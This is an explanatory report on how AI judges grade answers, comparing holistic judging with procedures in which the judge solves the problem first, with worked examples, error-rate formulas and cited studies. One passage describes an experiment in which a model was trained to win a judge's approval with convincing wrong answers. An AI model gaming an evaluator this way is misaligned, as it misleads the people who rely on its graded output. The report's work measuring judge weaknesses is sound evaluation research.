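# Grading by solving first: how an AI judge's own solution helps and misleads it

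## What it means for a judge to solve the problem first

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers from another language model or a person. It receives a question and an answer to it (the candidate) and returns a verdict, which may be "correct" or "incorrect", a score out of ten, or a preference between two candidates. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and made the first systematic case for it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures measure agreement about preferences, and people can prefer an answer that is wrong. The same paper contains cases where GPT-4 misgraded school arithmetic that it could do by itself.

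These verdicts are most visible in benchmarks. Arena-Hard v2.0, for example, ranks chat models by having a judge compare their answers to a fixed set of prompts with a baseline model's answers. Developers also use judges for best-of-N selection, in which they sample several answers to one question, have the judge score each, and keep the best. In *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), the grading model scores each candidate solution between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred answer. A verdict can also serve as a reward in training. A model writes answers, a judge accepts or rejects them, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like the accepted ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a growing family of such methods, some of which use the same model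 as both writer and judge.

The effect of a single wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. A ranking averages over hundreds of verdicts, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but best-of-N selection and training use verdicts one at a time. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran an unchanged Arena-Hard judge on the same 500 prompts and the same answers. The overall score moved by about one point, but the win, tie or loss outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines nevertheless treat the judge's output as ground truth or adjust it with rules of thumb.

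A judge is needed when a question has no answer key or when a program can't compare a response with the key. Many questions have no single right answer. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions built by Zheng and colleagues, includes a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and no key could list all the acceptable posts. Other questions do have one right answer, but nobody has written it down, and doing so costs money. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), experts produced 160 business and finance questions with answers by hand, and each question took about an hour. A developer who wants to train a model on a hundred thousand new problems can't pay for that. In these cases, it is tempting to let the judge work out the missing answer itself.

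### Reading and solving

The plainest way to use a judge is holistic judgment. The judge reads the question and the candidate and gives an overall verdict, with no other answer to compare against. A prompt for it might run:

> Here is a question and an answer to it. Look for mistakes in the answer, explain your assessment briefly, and end with "correct" or "incorrect".

In solve-then-judge grading the judge works the problem before it gives its verdict:

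> Here is a question and an answer to it. First solve the question yourself, step by step, and write down your final answer. Then compare the given answer with yours, and end with "correct" or "incorrect".

Both styles are old for this field. Zheng and colleagues used a general, holistic prompt that listed qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, and a solve-first prompt for mathematics and reasoning. The original Arena-Hard prompt, in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), required the judge to write its own answer to every prompt, whatever the subject. Yorke found the same instruction in the default setup of version 2.0. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges, tests the Arena-Hard judge alongside a "Vanilla" judge that only names the response it prefers.

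A judge grading holistically can still check a solution line by line without producing its own. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes a grading prompt that instructs the judge to check the algebra, test proposed roots by substitution and look at edge cases, but forbids it to write a new full solution. The prompt also mentions an expected answer, so it isn't a pure example. The difference between holistic judgment and solving first is whether the judge has its own answer when it decides.

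That answer then acts as a reference answer, the standard against which the judge compares the candidate. Reference answers can also come from a textbook or a human expert, and one written by the judge is called a self-generated reference. A matching rule determines whether the candidate and the reference count as the same answer. The rule can be simple equality for a number, but for a paragraph of explanation the judge usually does the matching itself, which leaves it a lot of discretion. The judge can solve and compare in one prompt or in separate calls, and the order of the steps matters a good deal.

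### One triangle, four outcomes

MT-Bench contains the following question. A triangle has its vertices at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). What is its area? A standard formula gives the area from the coordinates:

$$\text{Area}=\tfrac12\,\bigl|x_1(y_2-y_3)+x_2(y_3-y_1)+x_3(y_1-y_2)\bigr|$$

With these three points, the terms inside the bars are 0, −3 and −3. They sum to −6, so the area is half of 6, or 3. We can check this independently, because the two sides that start at the origin meet at a right angle and have lengths √2 and 3√2, so the area is half their product, which is also 3.

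The reference answer that came with MT-Bench was 0. GPT-4 had written it using the correct formula but had turned the middle term, (−1) × 3, into +3. The terms then cancelled, and GPT-4 wrote that the three points lie on one line and form no triangle. Krumdick and colleagues printed this reference next to a corrected one. Zheng and colleagues had set up the benchmark so that GPT-4 first answered such questions and then graded with its answer in view, so the 0 is a real example of a wrong self-generated reference.

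Now take a judge with the strictest matching rule. It accepts a candidate if and only if the candidate's number equals the judge's own. Suppose the judge got either 3 or 0, and the candidates' answers are 3, 0 (from the same sign slip), and 6 (the right sum, but not halved).

| Judge's own answer | Candidate's answer | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right) | 3 (right) | accept | yes |
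| 3 (right) | 0 or 6 (wrong) | reject | yes |
| 0 (wrong) | 3 (right) | reject | no |
| 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | accept | no |
| 0 (wrong) | 6 (wrong) | reject | yes, for a bad reason |

The table has five rows but four outcomes, because the last two rows both cover the case where judge and candidate are wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also sorts its test cases by whether the judge can answer the question correctly and whether the candidate did.

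A judge that gets the correct answer, 3, will reject a candidate's answer of 0 however fluent the derivation is, which is the appeal of solving first. But if the judge gets 0, it will mark down every correct answer to this question. Lin and colleagues name this as a risk of their own method.

When the judge and the candidate are both wrong, the verdict depends on whether their answers match. If the candidate made the same slip as the judge, both get 0, and the judge accepts a wrong answer that its own solution seems to confirm independently. If the candidate forgot to halve, its answer of 6 differs from the judge's 0, and the judge rejects it. That verdict counts as correct when the judge is scored, but the judge would have rejected the correct answer, 3, for the same reason. Its explanation, that the points lie on one line, would also mislead anyone who used it as feedback.

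Three rates describe how often these things happen, and we can define them using the triangle question. Suppose ten candidates answer it, and five say 3, two say 0 and three say 6.

- The false acceptance rate is the share of *wrong* candidates that the judge accepts. A judge that has 0 accepts two of the five wrong ones, so its rate is 40%. A judge that has 3 accepts none of them.
- The false rejection rate is the share of *correct* candidates that the judge rejects. The judge with 0 rejects all five, which is 100%. The judge with 3 again scores zero.
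- The solve rate is the share of problems that the judge answers correctly itself. One triangle can only contribute a success or a failure, so this rate needs a set of problems.

Many papers call the first two the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate. Each has its own denominator, and either one alone can mislead. If all five wrong candidates had said 6, the judge that answered 0 would have had a false acceptance rate of zero, the same as a judge that knew the answer, while still rejecting every correct candidate. Accuracy alone also doesn't show which kinds of candidates a judge gets right. In the original ten, the judge that answered 0 gets three verdicts right, all on the candidates that said 6.

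Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning references were wrong or inconsistent. The other 25 were sound, which gives an actual solve rate of about 63%. The model was the 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model would probably not get this triangle problem wrong. But the same situation arises whenever the questions are hard for the judging model.

### Two kinds of anchoring

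The table describes a judge that follows its matching rule mechanically, but actual judges read arguments, which can persuade them. Two different influences affect their verdicts, and they are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same wrong verdict.

Self-anchoring is a judge's tendency to favor its own solution when grading, whether or not that solution is right. Say the judge has computed 0, and the candidate answers 3 and gives the right-angle argument with both side lengths. A careful grader would notice the conflict, recheck its own work and find the lost minus sign. A self-anchored judge rejects the answer because it differs from its own. The same tendency is useful when the judge has computed 3 and the candidate offers a polished but wrong derivation of 0.

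In candidate anchoring, the answer under review biases the judge. The judge would get 3 if it worked alone, but it reads the candidate's derivation first, follows the formula line by line, misses the sign error because the surrounding steps look fine, and agrees that the area is 0. Zheng and colleagues recorded a case of this kind. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One candidate answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 chose the second, and in its working it added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the question separately, it answered 280.

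That last step also distinguishes the two. If a judge accepts the area of 0, one can give it the question alone in a fresh call. If it answers 3, it had the ability and the candidate misled it. If it answers 0, the judge and the candidate share a mistake, and hiding the candidate would not have helped. A model's answers vary from run to run, so it makes sense to ask several times.

The distinction matters because the remedy for candidate anchoring makes self-anchoring more dangerous. In blind solving, the judge solves the problem in a call that does not contain the candidate, which keeps the candidate's errors out of the judge's working. But if the judge must then grade by its own answer, the grade can only be as good as that answer. A judge that only reads the candidate can be persuaded by a flawed argument, but it may also recognise a sound proof that it would not have found itself, such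 as the right-angle argument for 3.

### The choice in practice

For some tasks, it is easy to decide whether a judge should solve first or just read and assess. There are thousands of acceptable ways to write a blog post about Hawaii, so a candidate's post is no worse for differing from the judge's own. A short numerical problem that the judge nearly always gets right, however, is close to the ideal case for solving first.

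Most of the interesting tasks lie between these. The judge can solve some of the problems, and its mistakes may or may not match the candidates' mistakes. Checking can also be much easier than solving. A proposed root of an equation can be tested by substitution, and anyone who plots the three points of the triangle can see that they do not lie on a line, without calculating an area. On such problems a judge might assess an answer well even if it could not have produced it. The choice is awkward because whoever sets up the grading must make it without knowing which of the judge's solutions are wrong.

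## Setting the order of steps: before or after reading the candidate

A judge told to solve the problem first may have the candidate in its prompt while it works, or receive it only afterwards. Once the judge has its own answer, it can decide how to weigh the two answers, or a fixed rule can accept the candidate only if they match. Researchers have tried at least four arrangements of these steps, and in one experiment the share of wrong answers accepted varied sixtyfold between them.

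### Four procedures

The recompute prompt takes the least work to set up. The judge gets the question and the candidate in one call, with an instruction to work the problem out before giving a verdict. On the triangle question, it would have the three vertices and a candidate's derivation of 0 before writing anything. It might then produce its own full solution, but the procedure doesn't prevent it from following the candidate's lines one by one and treating that as solving, or from going straight to a verdict.

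A judge can instead solve the question in one call and grade the candidate in another. In the first call it sees only the question. The software then copies its solution into a grading prompt, under a heading such as "reference answer", next to the question and the candidate. The candidate can't influence this self-generated reference, because the judge hadn't seen the candidate when solving, but it can still influence the verdict. In Lin and colleagues' grading prompt, the judge also solves the question again and compares the new answer with both the reference and the candidate. In their printed example, Leo has 20 apples, gives away half, buys 12 and bakes 5 into a pie. The reference answer is 17 and the candidate's is 11, and the judge sees both while solving again.

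Leaving the verdict to the judge lets a sound argument in the candidate correct a wrong reference, but it also makes verdicts harder to predict. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) that scores become unreliable when a supplied reference conflicts with what the judge model learned in training. A judge should disagree with its own reference less often than with someone else's, but it still can if it solves a problem on one run and fails on the next.

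Commit-first judging goes back to a single call with the candidate in view, but the judge must state its own answer in a fixed form before it makes any comparison. A prompt might run:

> Here is a question and an answer to it. Before you discuss the given answer, solve the question yourself and write a line that begins "My answer:". Then compare the two final answers.

In Zhou's version of this procedure, the judge's role ends with that line. The software then accepts the candidate only if its final answer matches the one the judge committed to. If the judge wrote "My answer: 3", the software rejects a candidate whose final answer is 0, however good its derivation looks.

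In blind solving, the judge sees only the question and solves it. A program then extracts the judge's final answer and uses a matching rule to compare it with the candidate's. Comparing plain numbers doesn't require a second call to the model. For answers in words or algebra, a second call can do the matching, and it needs only the two final answers, so the judge never sees the candidate's persuasive reasoning.

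| Procedure | In view while the judge solves | In view at the verdict | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute prompt | question and candidate | the same, plus any working | the judge |
| Self-generated reference | question | question, reference and candidate | the judge |
| Commit-first judging (Zhou's version) | question and candidate | the two final answers | a matching rule |
| Blind solving | question | the two final answers | a matching rule |

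The procedures also differ in how much compute they use. Ten candidates for the triangle question need ten recompute calls, each with a fresh attempt at the problem, but a single blind solution can be reused for all ten. Reusing it saves compute but adds one risk. If the blind solution is 0, all ten verdicts rest on the same mistake, whereas ten separate attempts might go wrong on only some candidates.

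### From MT-Bench to trained judges

Zheng and colleagues made the first comparison of these procedures. They had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, two fairly weak models of the time. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, for 20 verdicts per prompt, and they counted a failure whenever it called an incorrect answer correct. With the default holistic prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20. With a recompute prompt, which they called the chain-of-thought judge, it failed 6 times. When it first solved the question in a separate call and then graded with its own answer as the reference, it failed 3 times.

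Zheng and colleagues added the separate call because the recompute prompt had not stopped GPT-4 from copying. The prompt told it to solve the question "independently", but they found that in many cases it made exactly the same mistake as the answers it was given. One of their examples asks how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The solutions lie strictly between −15 and 5, so the answer is the 19 integers from −14 to 4. One candidate answered 19. The other found the right range but miscounted it as 20. GPT-4's own solution repeated the second candidate's derivation almost word for word, arrived at 20, and marked the correct answer wrong. When the researchers gave it the question alone, GPT-4 split the range at −5, counted ten integers on one side and nine on the other, and got 19.

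This case is good evidence of candidate anchoring, because GPT-4 wrote out its working and readers can see where it came from. The failure counts are weaker evidence. If the recompute and reference prompts were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 6 against 3 about 45% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). For the holistic and recompute prompts, at 14 against 6, the figure is about 3%. Both figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat ten questions asked twice as 20 separate trials. The experiment therefore gives fair support to the claim that a recompute prompt beats a holistic one on mathematics, but very little to the claim that a separate call beats a recompute prompt. The counts also leave out correct answers that GPT-4 rejected. This omission matters most for the reference prompt, because Krumdick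 and colleagues describe the references as unfiltered model output, and the triangle's 0 was among them.

Later work made solving part of the judge's training. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained one model both to write correct solutions and to check candidates. When it checks, it goes through the candidate's steps and writes an "expected answer" beside a step it finds wrong. Zhou describes such verifiers as trained to solve before they judge, but at grading time they work through the candidate without first committing to an answer. The judge in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to commit-first judging. It classifies each task as chat or reasoning, and on reasoning tasks its system prompt has it write its own solution between special tags before it evaluates two candidates. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded its judge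 for picking the better of two responses and for doing so in both orders, and during training the judge learned to write reference answers in its reasoning. All three kinds of judge have the candidates in the prompt from the start and reach the final verdict themselves, with no matching rule.

### Zhou's comparison of step orders

The largest reported differences between the procedures are in Zhou's July 2026 preprint. The questions come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and the judge is Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The wrong candidates were unusually convincing because they came from a copy of Qwen3-4B that Zhou had trained to win the judge's approval. The table gives the false acceptance rates on candidates produced after that training, along with two features of the set-up that matter.

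| Procedure | False acceptance rate | Questions | What decided | Room to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scoring | 0.89 | 128 | the judge's score | 256 tokens |
| Recompute prompt | 0.719 | 128 | the judge's score | no separate figure |
| Commit-first judging | 0.012 | 128 | a match | no figure for GSM8K |
| Blind solving | 0.010 | 1,319 | a match | 2,048 tokens in a related run |

About 90 of the 128 candidates were wrong, so the recompute prompt let through roughly 64 wrong answers and commit-first judging let through about one. Blind solving accepted wrong answers at a rate of 0.012 on candidates from before the training and 0.010 on those from afterwards. It accepted 97% of the correct answers, so its low rate did not come from rejecting everything.

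A second model gave a similar result. When Llama-3.1-8B scored the candidates without committing first, it accepted correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When Zhou had it commit first, the difference rose to 91 points and the false acceptance rate was 0.035, averaged over three runs. This replication didn't include a recompute prompt, so we can't tell from it whether committing first is better than being told to solve the problem.

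Zhou concludes that independence from the candidate is what matters. The paper describes the recompute and commit-first judges as the same model with the same candidate in view, "differing only in whether it commits first". But the appendix describes two other differences, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole drop from 0.719 to 0.012.

One is how much the judge had room to write. The plain judge could write at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and its whole reply had to be a small structured record in JSON format with a score for the answer, a score for the reasoning and an explanation. Its system prompt told it to solve the problem independently, but the format had no place for a solution and put both scores before the explanation. Zhou describes the recompute prompt as an additional instruction to this same judge and mentions no larger budget for it.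 The appendix gives no budget for commit-first judging on GSM8K. It does report that, in a replication in which Gemma-3-12B wrote the candidates, the judge that read them had 256 tokens and the blind solver had 2,048 with reasoning switched on, because, as Zhou notes, an independent solution needs the space.

This could explain a lot. Zhou's results show how much Qwen3-4B depends on room to reason. It answered 21% of the GSM8K test questions correctly when it had to reply in JSON with reasoning suppressed, and about 93% when it acted as the blind solver. The judge's format was not identical to the suppressed one, so 21% is only a rough guide to what it could work out in 256 tokens. Still, a judge in that position may accept a wrong answer because it never found the right one, even if the candidate didn't mislead it. The check for candidate anchoring described earlier, asking the judge the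 same question without the candidate, works only if both calls allow the same amount of reasoning.

The acceptance rule changed as well. The plain judge accepted a candidate if it scored at least 0.5, and the recompute judge also ended with a score. Under commit-first judging and blind solving, the software accepted a candidate only if its answer exactly matched the judge's own. Suppose a recompute judge works out that the triangle has area 3, then reads a tidy derivation of 0 and gives it 0.6. The candidate passes, but the exact-match rule would have rejected it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from having the software decide the verdict, regardless of the order of the steps.

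Zhou argues that the recompute judge was anchored. Its false acceptance rate is about ten times the limit for an independent solver (the next section derives this limit), and Zhou calculates from the excess that at least 1.2 bits of information leaked from the candidate into the judge's "own" solution. But the calculation assumes that the judge followed the instruction to solve and then compare, which is uncertain when the reply is short and in a fixed format.

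Two more runs on GSM8K would separate the explanations. One would give the recompute prompt 2,048 tokens and reasoning, and the other would let a commit-first judge score the candidate freely after stating its answer. The paper's closest experiment uses programming problems. Software can't grade these by comparing two programs as text, so the judge commits to a solution and then scores the candidate itself. Committing first helped much less here than on GSM8K, but the task was also harder for the judge, so this result doesn't separate the explanations either.

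The order of steps probably matters, since GPT-4 had plenty of space to write in the MT-Bench example and still copied the candidate's miscount. But we don't know how much of Zhou's sixtyfold difference comes from order. This hardly affects someone who adopts a blind solution, a proper reasoning budget and a matching rule together, because that combination worked on these problems. Someone who only adds "state your answer first" to an existing short prompt can't count on a false acceptance rate of 1%. Zhou's figure of 0.719 is also weak evidence of how often a current reasoning model with a recompute prompt would go wrong, since such a model may work for thousands of tokens before it gives a verdict.

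### What a single call cannot guarantee

Commit-first judging has a weakness that a larger budget doesn't cure. A language model produces each token from everything that precedes it in its context, and in a single call the context includes the candidate. Write q for the question, c for the candidate and s for the answer that the judge commits to. The two procedures then draw s from different distributions:

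$$\text{commit-first: } s \sim p(s \mid q, c) \qquad\qquad \text{blind solving: } s \sim p(s \mid q)$$

The instruction to answer before comparing does not remove c from the first expression. Moving the candidate to the end of the prompt does not remove it either, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first token.

A reasoning model writes a long stretch of reasoning before its visible reply, and the software often discards that reasoning or never receives it. Even if the visible reply begins with "My answer: 0", in the right form and place, the judge may already have adopted the candidate's result in its hidden reasoning. Telling the judge to ignore the candidate until it has committed to an answer may help, but the software cannot enforce this instruction.

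With reasoning switched off, a judge that must begin its reply with "My answer:" has to answer without any working, which is close to guessing on a problem of several steps. It can instead write its working in the visible reply and give its answer at the end. A person can then check the working for copied steps, as with GPT-4 and the inequality, but the judge still has the candidate in view while it works.

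Zhou's experiment shows little sign that candidates leak into the judge's committed answer. The commit-first judge stated the correct answer 97% of the time, even though some of the candidates it was reading were wrong. But the judge could nearly always solve these problems, and a candidate probably has more influence when the judge is unsure. Leakage is easy to test for, by having the judge solve each question several times with a wrong candidate in the prompt and several times without it, using the same budget, and counting how often its answer matches the candidate's. Some matches will occur in both conditions because models share mistakes, but a clear excess when the candidate is visible is leakage.

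Solving in a separate call removes the need for this test if the judge can't see the candidate during that call, either in conversation history shared with an earlier grading call or by opening files or searching a database. A two-turn conversation also works if the software sends the candidate only after the judge has answered the question in the first turn. A separate call still doesn't protect against mistakes that the judge and the candidate's author share.

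The literature uses the name "commit-first" on both sides of this distinction. In Zhou's paper, the commit-first judge has the candidate in its prompt throughout. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, credits the method to Zhou but describes the judge as seeing only the question until it has fixed its answer. In Gozel's own coding experiment, the judge solved each task before any scoring began, so in this report's terms it was solving blind.

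### What evaluation software does by default

Most developers start with a judge template from an evaluation framework, a software library for testing AI systems. Gozel's preprint, dated September 2026, includes a census of the default judge templates and documented examples in eight of these frameworks: DeepEval, Ragas, Promptfoo, OpenAI Evals, Braintrust autoevals, LangChain, Arize Phoenix and MLflow. It covers 27 configurations, or 24 without the three that grade subjective qualities, for which an answer fixed in advance makes no clear sense.

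The census counted a configuration as commit-first if the judge had to state its own answer in machine-readable form before any comparison with the candidate, and if a match with that answer decided acceptance. None of the 24 configurations met both conditions. Each makes a single call with the question, the candidate and any reference together, and the judge returns an overall score. Nine are recompute prompts descended from one template, which developers copied from project to project along with a distinctive typing error that Gozel used to trace its spread. Thirteen configurations give the judge a reference answer.

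Anyone can check these counts, because Gozel ties every verdict to a package version, a file path and a digital fingerprint of the file. The counts describe the defaults at one date, and teams often edit a template after they copy it. The second condition is also strict, because a judge that writes out a careful solution and then decides the verdict itself, as the Arena-Hard judge does, would fail it.

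Gozel goes beyond the counts in saying that the teams behind the nine recompute prompts noticed the problem and shipped the version that does not work. The evidence that this version does not work is Zhou's 0.719, which comes from one small judge that may have had no room to recompute anything, grading answers that training had made convincing to it. In the MT-Bench comparison, however, a recompute prompt cut the failures from 14 to 6. Zhou's and Gozel's papers are both single-author preprints, and Gozel declares a competing interest as the founder of a company that assesses automated evaluators. No independent group appears to have repeated either the comparison of step orders or the census.

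A developer who wants blind solving will therefore have to build it. For numerical answers, this takes one extra call and a few lines of code to extract and compare the results. An easier way is to use one of the thirteen templates with a place for a reference and fill that place with the judge's own solution from a separate call. This is the self-generated reference procedure that Zheng and colleagues tried in 2023, and the judge can still overrule its own answer.

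## Calculating when the judge's own solution helps

When a matching rule decides the verdict, a developer can calculate the judge's error rates from a few quantities they can measure or estimate. This calculation applies to questions with one right answer, where the software accepts a candidate if and only if its final answer equals the judge's own. It covers blind solving and Zhou's version of commit-first judging, but not a judge that sees its own solution as a reference and may overrule it.

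### The two error rates

A correct candidate is accepted only if the judge's own answer is also right. If the judge solves a fraction $s_1$ of the problems where the candidate is right, it rejects a fraction $1-s_1$ of the correct candidates.

A wrong candidate gets through only if the judge also gets the problem wrong and arrives at the same wrong answer. Write $s_0$ for the judge's solve rate on the problems where the candidate is wrong, and $m$ for the chance that the two answers coincide when both are wrong. Then

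$$\text{false rejection rate} = 1 - s_1 \qquad\qquad \text{false acceptance rate} = (1 - s_0)\,m$$

These formulas reproduce the earlier rates for the triangle judge that computed 0. Both of its solve rates are zero, and $m$ is 0.4 because two of the five wrong candidates also gave 0.

The calculation needs two solve rates for the judge because candidates tend to fail on the harder problems. Suppose that half the problems are easy and half are hard, and that the judge and the candidate's author each solve 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, without seeing each other's work. The judge's overall solve rate is 50%. But nine out of ten correct candidates answer easy problems, so $s_1$ is 0.82. Nine out of ten wrong candidates answer hard problems, so $s_0$ is 0.18.

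Real errors cluster. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges contradicted the human label on the same 38 items of one language dataset, although multiplying their separate error rates predicts far fewer than one such item. The paper notes that differences in difficulty could produce such clusters without any more specific shared flaw. Software engineers met the same problem when they had several teams write one program separately and hoped that the versions would fail on different inputs. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Eckhardt and Lee showed theoretically that engineers can't assume the versions fail independently. Because errors cluster, a single solve rate from a benchmark is likely to be too low for $s_1$ and too high for $s_0$.

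The value of $m$ depends on how many wrong answers are possible. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so $m = 1$. The judge's verdict is then right exactly when its own answer is right, so its grading accuracy equals its solve rate.

A question with $k$ options has $k-1$ wrong ones. If the judge's errors fall evenly on these and don't depend on the candidate's choice, the judge lands on the candidate's wrong option with probability $1/(k-1)$. That is 1/3 for four options and 1/9 for ten. Errors are rarely that even. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the chances that the judge and the candidate pick wrong option $i$, and they pick independently, then

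$$m = \sum_i p_i\,q_i$$

If both pick one tempting wrong option 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, $m$ is 0.66, about twice what it would be if they picked evenly among the three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses $1/(k-1)$ as its baseline for chance agreement, and nearly all the pairs of models it compares exceed it. When the answer can be any number, $m$ can be close to zero if the slips are random, or high if most solvers make the same slip.

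### Correct answers that the rule does not recognise

So far the matching rule recognises every right answer. A real rule sometimes fails to see that two right answers are the same, because one is a fraction and the other a decimal. Let $v$ be the share of such pairs that it does recognise. The judge then accepts a share $s_1 v$ of the correct candidates, and

$$\text{false rejection rate} = 1 - s_1 v$$

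*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example. Each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, and the question asks for the probability that exactly four do. The answer key had 448/15625 and the model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but an exact-match rule rejected it. On 500 answers to competition mathematics problems, the paper's rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. It therefore rejected at least 52/500, or 10.4%, of the correct answers, so $v$ was at most about 0.90.

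A language model can do the matching instead, but it makes some errors. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) collected 4,530 free-text answers to numerical questions about solar cells, calculated the right answers from a database of device records, and gave judges those right answers as references. With a reference that is always right, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are in effect 1, so any remaining errors come from the matching. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 2.3% of the correct answers, so its $v$ is about 0.98. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, rejected 16.6%, so its $v$ is about 0.83. It also accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers. The formulas above have no term for that error, because they assume a rule that never matches two different answers.

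### Two invented cases

The following cases show how much the result depends on the problems. All the rates are invented for illustration. Each set has 1,000 candidates, and $v$ is 1.

In the easy set, 600 candidates are correct, $s_1 = 0.9$, $s_0 = 0.5$ and $m = 0.3$. The solving judge accepts 540 of the 600 correct candidates. Its false acceptance rate is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it accepts 60 of the 400 wrong ones and rejects 340. A holistic judge on the same set accepts 95% of the correct candidates and 45% of the wrong ones.

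The hard set has 300 correct and 700 wrong candidates, with $s_1 = 0.4$, $s_0 = 0.2$ and $m = 0.5$. The solving judge accepts 120 of the correct candidates. Its false acceptance rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it accepts 280 of the wrong ones and rejects 420. The holistic judge accepts 80% of the correct candidates in this set and, as before, 45% of the wrong ones.

| | Easy set, solving | Easy set, holistic | Hard set, solving | Hard set, holistic |
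|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates accepted | 540 of 600 | 570 of 600 | 120 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Wrong candidates rejected | 340 of 400 | 220 of 400 | 420 of 700 | 385 of 700 |
| Right verdicts out of 1,000 | 880 | 790 | 540 | 625 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 90% | 76% | 30% | 43% |

On the easy set, solving first makes the judge wrongly reject 30 correct answers but catch 120 more wrong ones, even though it can solve only half of the problems that the candidates got wrong. When it fails to solve one of those problems, its answer usually differs from the candidate's, so it still rejects the candidate's answer.

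On the hard set, the solving judge accepts 40% of the correct candidates and 40% of the wrong ones, so its verdict carries no information about whether a candidate is correct. Before grading, 30% of the candidates were correct, and 30% of the accepted ones are correct too.

The 540 right verdicts look better than that only because most candidates are wrong, and every rejection of a wrong candidate counts as a right verdict. In 280 of the 540, the judge's own answer was also wrong and merely differed from the candidate's. Rejecting all 1,000 candidates without reading them would give 700 right verdicts, more than either judge got.

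On the easy set, the solving judge's estimate of the candidates' accuracy also hides its errors. The judge accepts 600 candidates, the same number as are correct, because its 60 false rejections cancel its 60 false acceptances. Its estimate is therefore exactly right even though 120 of its verdicts are wrong. Han and colleagues found nearly the same thing when they gave Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved passages from the literature in place of the right answers. The model estimated overall accuracy at 20.8%, against a true 20.4%, while rejecting a third of the correct answers.

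The holistic rates in these cases are plausible for some judges but not for others. When Han and colleagues showed judges only the question and the answer, Qwen3-14B accepted 59% of the correct answers and 46% of the wrong ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 69% and 11%. On the invented hard set, a holistic judge with Qwen3-14B's rates would get about 557 verdicts right, barely more than the useless solving judge, and one with Claude Opus 5.5's rates would get about 830. These rates come from solar-cell questions whose answers depend on hundreds of device records, so they may not carry over to mathematics. But they show that holistic judgment varies widely in quality, and that a weak solution should be compared with the holistic judge actually available.

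### The break-even condition

The solving judge's verdict carries useful information only if the judge accepts correct candidates more often than wrong ones:

$$s_1 v > (1 - s_0)\,m$$

On the hard set, both sides are 0.4. Suppose $v$ is 1 and both solve rates equal $s$. The condition then becomes $s > m/(1+m)$. For a yes/no question, this means a solve rate above 1/2. For $k$ options with evenly spread errors, it means a solve rate above $1/k$, the score from guessing. A judge that solves slightly better than chance therefore gives slightly informative verdicts, provided its errors don't cluster on the candidate's.

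The size of the advantage matters too. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that an acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by the true acceptance rate divided by the false acceptance rate:

$$\text{odds after acceptance} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{s_1 v}{(1-s_0)\,m}$$

On the easy set, the odds before grading are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them by the ratio, 0.9/0.15 = 6, gives odds of 9 to 1 after acceptance, which is the 90% in the table. On the hard set, the ratio is 1, so acceptance doesn't change the odds.

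Other papers make the same comparison with different measures. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use Youden's index, which is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. It is 0.75 for the solving judge on the easy set and zero on the hard set. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. This is the expected improvement from drawing new answers until the judge accepts one, with no limit on draws. The solving judge's gain is 30 percentage points on the easy set and zero on the hard set, compared with 16 and 13 for the holistic judge. All these measures take their neutral value when the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

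A judge that carries some information can still be worse than the alternative. Let $a$ be the share of candidates that are correct, and let the holistic judge accept a share $h_1$ of the correct candidates and $h_0$ of the wrong ones. The shares of right verdicts are

$$\text{solving: } a\,s_1 v + (1-a)\bigl[1-(1-s_0)m\bigr] \qquad\qquad \text{holistic: } a\,h_1 + (1-a)(1-h_0)$$

Solving first gives more right verdicts when the difference between these is positive, which rearranges to

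$$(1-a)\,\bigl[h_0 - (1-s_0)\,m\bigr] \;>\; a\,\bigl[h_1 - s_1 v\bigr]$$

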